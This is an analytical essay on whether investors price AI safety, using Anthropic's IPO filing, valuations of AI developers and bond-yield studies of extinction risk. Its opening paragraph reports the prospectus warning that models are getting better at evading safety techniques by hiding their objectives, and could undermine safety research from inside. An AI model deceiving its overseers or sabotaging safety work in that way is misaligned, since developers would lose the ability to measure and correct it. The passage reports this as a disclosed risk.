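Anthropic says its models write a large and growing share of its code and do a growing share of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work from inside. It says its models have become better at evading some safety techniques, partly by hiding their objectives, and that it may become less able to measure how well aligned they are. It also cites high-profile cyberattacks in which criminals used AI to find weaknesses and write malware, and warns that the whole insurance industry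 might not be able to cover a catastrophe.

These warnings are much more specific than the general ones most companies give about AI. They also serve Anthropic's interests, because American investors in a public share sale can sue over an important omission without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Its lawyers therefore have a strong reason to list every risk they can think of. Anthropic even warns that its public statements about AI risk could be used against it in court.

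In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026), a business school dean, objects that the prospectus treats harms only as possible costs to Anthropic. Chakravorti compared it with a register of 103 AI risks compiled with the charity Oxfam. The register includes harms to people in the Netherlands whom a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged and to Kenyan workers who had to label disturbing content. The prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of professional skills. Chakravorti wants a second document, a public risk statement, to cover harm to everyone else.

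This again reflects the difference between financial and impact materiality, and a prospectus is where one would most expect the financial test to determine what is included. But most of Chakravorti's examples involve other companies' systems, so their absence doesn't show that Anthropic hid harm it had caused.

Danger can also be hard to separate from good business news in these warnings. On 2 November, Anthropic amended the prospectus to say that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The threshold is for AI that dramatically speeds up progress in AI. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, explains that crossing it could trigger extra safety rules. But Mowshowitz describes AI that improves AI as the core of Anthropic's business plan. An investor could reasonably have responded to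 the amendment by valuing the shares lower because of the danger or higher because of the growth.

### The Pentagon dispute and the price of refusing

Anthropic's dispute with the US government is the clearest case of a developer risking revenue over the use of its models. Anthropic refused to let the military use them for every lawful purpose, objecting in particular to mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War labelled the company a supply-chain risk.

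Nolan reports that a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, finding that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. A divided appeals court upheld the label in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

Anthropic's direct loss was small, since its 2025 defence contract was worth up to $200 million, about 1% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The larger threat was to its business with other customers. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts ruled, and that customers might delay purchases or ask for extra contractual protection.

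Anthropic also expects more trouble of this kind. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the company's warnings that officials could investigate it, apply rules to it selectively, or treat it worse in contracts and in visa decisions for its staff. Anthropic says it will keep speaking out on AI policy anyway. The prospectus lists other unresolved problems with the federal government, including a Federal Trade Commission inquiry and the possible return of export controls.

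Retaliation can make a safety policy lower a company's value to investors, even when the policy prevents some harm to the company. If a policy prevents $10 million of expected harm but provokes $50 million of lost sales, the market should value the company $40 million lower for having it. A competitor with looser limits may gain the business, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within a day of Trump's order.

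Even so, investors kept raising Anthropic's valuation. It was $380 billion earlier in February, two weeks before the order. In late May the company raised $65 billion at a $965 billion valuation, which put it above OpenAI for the first time, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). This rules out a crippling penalty, but growth this large could mask a penalty of a few percent, or a reward.

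### Does safety win business customers?

Anthropic has long argued that safety and sales go together. Its president, Daniela Amodei, has compared publishing the company's safety failures to a carmaker releasing crash-test results. A bank choosing an AI system for its customers has reason to prefer one that rarely invents facts or leaks data.

Some investors repeat the argument. The investment firm inter.capital says Claude stands out partly because of Anthropic's reliability for regulated industries, which it attributes to the company's public-benefit status, its trust and its published safety research. But the firm was pitching the shares, and it puts coding ability first. It cites surveys in which Claude handled 42–54% of businesses' AI coding work, compared with about 21% for OpenAI.

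Those figures match surveys by Menlo Ventures, a venture firm that has invested in Anthropic, so the figures are less independent than inter.capital suggests. Menlo also concluded in 2025 that businesses changed models mainly to get better performance. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, was selling at an annual rate of $1 billion in November 2025 and $2.5 billion three months later. Anthropic's corporate structure and reputation for safety changed far less over those three months.

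Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew 144% between the first and second quarters of 2026, then 47% in the third. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with competitors', along with possible seasonal effects and customers' concerns about data retention. If safety were the main reason customers bought, weaker models should have mattered less. But Mowshowitz's explanation is a judgement rather than a measurement, and 47% growth in a quarter is still very fast.

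At the end of September 2026, Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers who had each spent at least $100,000 over the past year, including about 250 who had spent more than $10 million. Its net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year before. So the Pentagon dispute had not driven customers away on any large scale, but the figures don't show why customers spent what they did.

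Claude's app went to the top of Apple's American download chart the day after Trump's order, which is some evidence that taking a stand can attract customers. But these were consumers rather than businesses, and the dispute also gave Claude a lot of free publicity.

The overlap between safety and quality is part of the difficulty. A model that follows instructions reliably is both safer and more useful, so a customer can pay for this kind of safety without thinking of it as safety. The same customer has little reason to pay for research into whether a future model might deceive its developers. Tsoy's travel agencies behave the same way.

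### Anthropic's first two weeks on the market

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. They closed that day at just over $97, 17% above the offer price, while American share indexes hit seven-month lows, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026). The next day they fell more than 10% as a sell-off in AI shares spread, according to *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn* (Dina, 2026).

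| Date in 2026 | Price of one share |
|---|---|
| 18 November (offer price) | $83 |
| 19 November (close) | just over $97 |
| Week of 23 November (low) | $73.85 |
| 27 November (close, worked back from the next day) | about $92 |
| 30 November (close) | $106.45 |
| 3 December (high during the day) | above $123 |

AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) is the source for the low and the 30 November close. It mentions a debate about the company's growth, its spending and proposals to slow some AI development, but none of these explains why the shares rose so sharply.

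Anthropic's largest one-day share gains were far bigger than the market's. Its shares rose 11% on 27 November, while the Nasdaq Composite rose 2.3% (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday*, 2026). On the next trading day, they rose 15.9% and the index rose 1.45% (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher*, 2026).

On that second day, 30 November, Anthropic also published four papers on cryptography, one of which described a new attack that an internal Claude model had found. The shares reached a record on 3 December as investors weighed a statement by American agencies that recent AI advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to encryption in use, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026). If the papers moved the shares at all, investors seem to have seen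 an AI that can attack encryption as a sign of a strong product. But Anthropic was also about to enter the Nasdaq-100, which obliges funds that track the index to buy its shares, according to *IPO-Absturz vergessen* (2026), a German market report.

By 3 December Anthropic had traded for only ten days, too few for a proper event study. If its share price typically varies by 10% a day, which these movements make plausible, only a fall of about 20% would stand out. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, that is $300 billion, far more than any AI failure has yet cost.

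### Money for xAI and for Safe Superintelligence

If investors penalised developers for weak safety, Elon Musk's company xAI should have had trouble raising money. In July 2025 its chatbot Grok praised Hitler in posts on the social network X. Around the end of that year, users used Grok to produce sexualised images of real women and of children, and several governments opened investigations.

On 6 January 2026, during that scandal, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion, $5 billion more than planned. The round reportedly valued it at about $230 billion, roughly double its value the previous March. Investors had probably agreed most of the terms before the scandal over the images, but they had known about the Hitler posts for six months. They were also paying for Musk's record, huge data centres and access to X's users, so a modest discount for safety could have gone unnoticed.

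SpaceX bought xAI in February for $250 billion. That price is even weaker evidence, because Musk controlled both companies. When SpaceX sold shares to the public in June, buyers got xAI along with a rocket business and a satellite network, so no one can tell from SpaceX's share price what they thought of Grok.

Ilya Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI, with the single aim of building a safe AI more capable than people. The company planned to sell nothing until it had built one, so that commercial pressure would not interfere with safety. Investors gave it $1 billion that September at a reported $5 billion valuation, and another $2 billion in April 2025 at $32 billion.

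Safe Superintelligence, which had no revenue or product, seems the clearest example of investors paying for safety, though they were also backing Sutskever, one of the best-known scientists in the field, and a safe superintelligence would be worth a fortune for its intelligence alone. Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation in July 2025, before it had a product. Safety was not its main promise, so a famous founder can evidently raise billions without emphasizing it. Safe Superintelligence's higher valuation of $32 billion might partly reflect its focus on safety, but Sutskever's scientific reputation could account for the whole difference.

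### Testing for a safety premium

Dividing each developer's valuation by its revenue removes some of the effect of size. In autumn 2025, investors valued OpenAI and Anthropic within a few weeks of each other. Anthropic was better known for safety, so if investors paid a large premium for safety, they should have valued Anthropic more highly per dollar of revenue.

| | Valuation | Yearly revenue at the current pace | Valuation ÷ revenue |
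|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2025 | $183 billion | about $5 billion | 37 |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | $500 billion | about $13 billion | 38 |

The two ratios are almost the same. Anthropic's revenue was growing faster, which normally means a higher ratio, so investors arguably applied a small discount to Anthropic. They may have worried about its governance, or thought OpenAI's revenue was more secure because it had hundreds of millions of users.

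Anthropic's own history allows a second test, using four times each quarter's revenue as the yearly pace.

| Anthropic in 2026 | Valuation | Yearly revenue at that quarter's pace | Valuation ÷ revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| February, before the Pentagon's label | $380 billion | $19 billion (first quarter) | 20 |
| May, after the label | $965 billion | $46 billion (second quarter) | 21 |
| November, at the offer price | about $1.5 trillion | $68 billion (third quarter) | 22 |

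Between February and November, Anthropic fell out with the government, lost in the appeals court, told investors that its technology might threaten humanity, and asked them to accept very little control. Throughout this period, investors valued it at 20 to 22 times its revenue. The calculation is crude, because slower growth should have lowered the ratio, rising prices for AI companies could have raised it, and opposing effects of safety news could have cancelled out. But nearly all of the increase in Anthropic's value matches the increase in its revenue, so there is little sign of a safety premium or penalty.

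This evidence best fits the view that markets penalize a company only for harm that comes back to it. Investors paid for sales, bargained hard over limits on their returns at OpenAI, and accepted safety rules that seemed unlikely to cost them much. Some evidence also supports the view that markets reward the appearance of governance, since at least one firm used Anthropic's trust and its public-benefit status to promote the company's shares. The evidence that markets penalize weak safety in general is poor, and xAI is the hardest case to reconcile with that view.

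Developers' sales records could be better evidence of whether customers reward safety than their valuations are. Large customers often compare several models before they sign, and Anthropic and OpenAI know which of these sales they won. When two models scored about equally on the customer's own tests and cost about the same, a researcher could check whether the developer with the better safety record won more often. If it did, and customers were willing to pay extra, there would be a safety premium even if no one could detect it in the share price.

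## Whether markets price the risk of an AI catastrophe

Anthropic warned investors of existential risks to humanity, but company law limits shareholders' losses to what they paid, so someone who bought a share at $83 could lose at most $83. The problem Shavell described, of companies that can't pay for all the harm they cause, is therefore worst in a catastrophe.

Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion could earn an extra $30 billion by releasing a model early, but with a 1% risk of a disaster that would do $50 trillion of harm. Its shareholders' expected loss is 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion, so the early release leaves them $20 billion better off in expectation. The expected harm to the world is $500 billion.

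Human extinction is even harder for a market to punish, because it makes every company worthless, whoever caused it. If a careless AI developer and a bakery chain each earn $100 million a year, and investors require a 10% return, each company is worth $1 billion. If investors then decide that the developer has created a 1% yearly chance of extinction, each company's value falls to $900 million, because each year's profit arrives only if people are still alive. Both companies' shares fall by the same 10%, so the developer's managers have no reason to think the market is punishing them in particular.

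An investor who bets on human extinction can't collect if it happens. The investor could still profit by betting against shares or bonds, but only if other investors become more worried while there is still time to spend the money. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish point out that if an AI system overpowered humanity overnight, prices would have no time to adjust.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) concludes that society invests far too little in reducing existential risk from AI. That conclusion is based on the benefit to everyone, and a developer's shareholders receive only a small part of it.

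### Why fear and hope should both raise interest rates

Share prices are also a poor guide to what investors believe about catastrophe, because hopes of higher profits can offset fears of extinction. Chow and colleagues argued in a January 2023 essay that interest rates are a better guide, and developed the argument later that year in an academic paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*.

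They start from people's reasons for saving. Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has less reason to save now, and so does someone who expects to be dead. If many people save less, borrowers have to offer more to attract the remaining savings. The real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation, therefore rises in both cases. Economists summarise this in the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + σg

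Here r is the real interest rate and g is the expected growth of consumption. The term σ (sigma) measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption to a mix of lean and rich years. The term ρ (rho) measures how heavily they discount the future, partly because they might not live to see it.

With a σ of 1 and a ρ of 1%, growth of 2% a year gives a real interest rate of 3%. If AI raised growth to 30%, the rate would be 31%. Extinction risk raises the rate through ρ. If people saw a 50% chance of extinction next year and expected no growth, a lender would need to get back $20 for every $10 lent to break even on average.

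Chow and colleagues calculated how much different forecasts of transformative AI should raise the 30-year real rate. They assumed that such AI had a 15% chance of killing everyone and would otherwise raise economic growth to 30%.

| Chance that transformative AI arrives | Predicted rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 percentage points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | about 3 points |
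| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

At the end of 2022, the American 30-year real interest rate was 1.6%, lower than the 2.8% that Chow and colleagues' model predicts with no prospect of transformative AI. They concluded that investors either did not expect transformative AI soon or were badly wrong.

By March 2026 the rate had reached 2.75%. In an interview for the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin called this the highest in 20 to 25 years but within historical norms. The rise since 2022 is about what the model predicts if investors went from ignoring transformative AI to seeing a 20% chance of it by 2043.

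However, the rise has other explanations. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, links high real borrowing costs to heavy bond sales by AI companies and governments. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, blames government deficits, because long-term rates hardly moved when AI shares fell in early November.

In Chow and colleagues' model, increasing the chance that transformative AI is misaligned from 0% to 100% raises the predicted interest rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. A rate of about 6% would therefore suggest that investors expected transformative AI, but it would be almost no evidence of whether they expected to survive it.

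### Objections to reading beliefs from interest rates

Some critics question whether growth from AI would raise interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that if AI creates products people badly want, such as treatments that add decades to life, they may value future money as much as they do now and keep saving for it. Chow and colleagues' academic paper accepts that this could break the link between growth and interest rates, although extinction risk would still raise them. A commenter on *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* thinks the objection weakens the case for higher rates but doesn't refute it, because new products have historically only slowed the decline in the value of extra spending as people get richer.

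The gains from AI might also go mainly to shareholders. In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the risk-free interest rate falls to nearly zero. Chow and colleagues had argued that inequality would matter less than it does in this model, since the wealthy have the most influence on interest rates and would have little reason to save.

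Fear of an AI disaster that ruined the economy but left most people alive could lower interest rates, because people would save more for a time when savings would be more valuable. Fear of extinction has the opposite effect because it discourages saving. If investors feared both kinds of catastrophe, the effects could cancel out, and interest rates could look normal even though investors were very worried.

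There is also little direct evidence that fear of extinction changes how much people save. Chow and colleagues rely mainly on studies of individuals. In Malawi, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment increased their life expectancy. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the idea that people who expect to die sooner invest less in the future. But someone worried about AI has only a disputed forecast rather than a diagnosis, and may sensibly plan for the case in which the forecast is wrong.

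### Bond yields around 30 model releases

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, asked whether interest rates move when investors learn something about AI, rather than whether rates are high. The latest version, from July 2026, covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model, starting with ChatGPT and ending with GPT-5.2.

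Andrews and Farboodi tracked the yields on American government bonds, meaning the yearly return a buyer gets by holding a bond until it matures. Yields fell around the releases, on average by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and were still lower six weeks later. For a 20-year bond that makes a single payment at the end, a fall of that size raises the price by about 2%. Yields on inflation-protected bonds fell too, so lower expected inflation can't be the whole explanation.

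To check whether this was luck, the researchers repeated the calculation with 5,000 sets of random dates. After adjusting for the number of bonds they tested, they found about a 4% chance of a change this extreme if releases had no effect, using a window from 15 trading days before a release to 15 after. With a window twice as long, the chance was 13%, which is too high to rule out luck.

Andrews and Farboodi then sorted the releases using Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. The typical forecast date for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around 17 releases and later around the other 13. Yields fell reliably only around the 17 releases that suggested faster progress. The direction of the result stayed the same when Andrews and Farboodi left out any three releases. This check matters because one of the releases, GPT-4, came four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed.

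Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) found something similar in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, using estimates of the long-run real interest rate. These estimates have risen by about 1 percentage point since 2020, but they fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points over the three-day periods around AI releases. So AI news does not seem to explain the rise, at least around model releases.

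### Why a fall in yields has several possible meanings

By Chow and colleagues' reasoning, a release that brings powerful AI closer should raise yields, whether investors hope for riches or fear extinction. Andrews and Farboodi found that yields fell instead. In their basic model, lower yields mean that investors expect slower growth, are more uncertain about growth, or see a lower chance of an extreme outcome, which is either extinction or such abundance that nobody needs money. They found little sign that uncertainty about growth had increased.

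A simplified version of the model shows why yields can't separate the first two explanations. If people dislike uneven consumption to a typical degree, the change in long-term yields is roughly

change in yield = 2 × change in expected growth + change in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome

The average release lowered yields in this calculation by 0.098 percentage points. Many combinations of beliefs fit that figure, including these:

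| Change in expected yearly growth | Change in yearly chance of an extreme outcome | Change in yield |
|---|---|---|
| −0.049 points | none | −0.098 points |
| none | −0.098 points | −0.098 points |
| −0.100 points | +0.102 points | −0.098 points |

In the last row, yields fall even though investors think an extreme outcome has become more likely. And even if the chance of an extreme outcome did fall, prices can't show which one investors now consider less likely. In an earlier version of the paper, Andrews and Farboodi called the two outcomes "doom" and "bliss" and showed that they have the same effect on prices, since money is useless after either.

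Extinction would make both ordinary and inflation-protected bonds worthless, so a change in extinction risk alone should leave the ratio of their prices unchanged. The ratio did change around AI releases, most clearly for bonds with long maturities. Something other than the chance of an extreme outcome must therefore have changed too, but the test can't measure how much each contributed to the price changes.

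The size of the effect is another reason for caution. If the whole fall came from a lower chance of extreme outcomes, the 30 releases together would have reduced the yearly chance by 2.93 percentage points. Unless the chance rose again between releases, investors must have initially put it at 2.93% a year or more, or about 45% over 20 years, and few investors behave as if they believed that.

Andrews and Farboodi therefore consider explanations that don't involve a change in extinction risk. AI might enrich shareholders while making workers worry about their wages, as in Maresca's model, or it might enrich wealthy people who save much of their gains. Both would increase demand for safe bonds. Faster growth could also improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer, although the price of insurance against a US default hardly moved around the releases.

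Investors also buy government bonds when they are nervous about AI companies' profits. Yields fell sharply in October 2026 as investors sold AI shares, according to MarketWatch's *The bond market now has an even bigger fear* (2026). On 15 October the 10-year yield fell by 0.09 percentage points to 5.10%, despite two worse-than-expected inflation reports (Yardeni (2026), *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*). Such nervousness probably doesn't explain the earlier falls in yields, because neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia's shares moved much around the 30 releases.

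Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, but that the data can't show what kind of transformation investors expect. That seems right. The results neither support nor rule out the idea that each new model makes investors more afraid of extinction.

### Investors who own a little of everything

Pension funds and index funds often own shares in thousands of companies, but even that much diversification can't protect them from a catastrophe that damages the whole economy. Some people argue that these funds therefore have a financial reason to demand safety, while a developer's other shareholders do not.

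Suppose a disaster would wipe out a developer worth $1 trillion and take $20 trillion off the value of other companies. Delaying a model for more testing would cost the developer $20 billion and reduce the chance of the disaster by half a percentage point. Shareholders who own only the developer would oppose the delay, because it would prevent only $5 billion of the developer's expected losses. Across all companies, it would prevent $105 billion of expected losses. A fund that owns 1% of every company would bear $200 million of the delay's cost and avoid $1.05 billion of expected losses.

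If some of the developer's lost profit went to competitors the fund also owned, the delay would cost the fund even less. This is the best financial argument that markets could penalize a developer for harm to others, but it doesn't cover harm to people that costs companies nothing.

These funds can't force a delay at Alphabet, Meta or Anthropic, because the founders can outvote them. But founder control can't explain why investors ask for so little. Amazon's shareholders rejected even a proposal for a report on AI's energy use, though large funds could have passed it.

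Fund managers also earn very little from preventing a disaster. In the example, the fund gains $850 million. A manager who charges a yearly fee of 0.05% of assets would earn an extra $425,000 a year from that gain, which might pay for one or two AI specialists. A competing manager whose fund owns the same shares would gain just as much without hiring anyone. Pension funds that manage their own money keep the full benefit, but they too can leave the work to others.

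Even a determined fund might not know what to ask for. If it sells its shares, Berk and van Binsbergen's estimate suggests the sale would barely affect the developer. If it persuades one developer to wait, a less careful one may release a similar model first, so the danger may not fall. The fund could ask every developer to slow down together, but some are private or based in countries where it has no influence, and an agreement among competitors to delay products could break competition law.

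Diversified investors also stand to gain from AI across their whole portfolios. A fund that thought the chance of catastrophe was tiny could reasonably want its companies to move faster on AI.

### A price for danger and a reason to reduce it

If investors came to fear extinction and real interest rates rose by 3 percentage points as a result, bond prices would reflect the danger. But the increase would be the same for the most careful developer, the most reckless one, and a family taking out a mortgage. Neither developer could raise money more cheaply by doing more safety research.

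If investors' fears about the future pushed up interest rates, data centres would be more expensive to finance, which might slow AI development. Higher rates would also lead profit-seeking companies to spend less on long-term precautions. Preventing a $100 million loss 20 years from now is worth about $55 million today at a real rate of 3%, but only $31 million at 6%.

A market gives an individual developer a reason to be careful only if the price depends on what that developer does. Insurance premiums could work this way for disasters that people survive, but insurers are wary of covering faults that could cause many claims at once. A fall in share price can also punish a single developer, but the loss can't exceed the company's entire value.

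This fits the view that markets penalise companies only for harm the companies themselves would suffer, since most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people and companies with no stake in the developer. The main challenge to that view is the diversified-investor argument, which voting records could test. Researchers could compare how funds that own the whole market and funds that own mainly AI companies vote on proposals for costly safety measures, such as delaying a release. If the diversified funds were much more likely to vote in favour, and developers then delayed releases, investors would have made those developers pay to prevent harm that would mostly have fallen on others.
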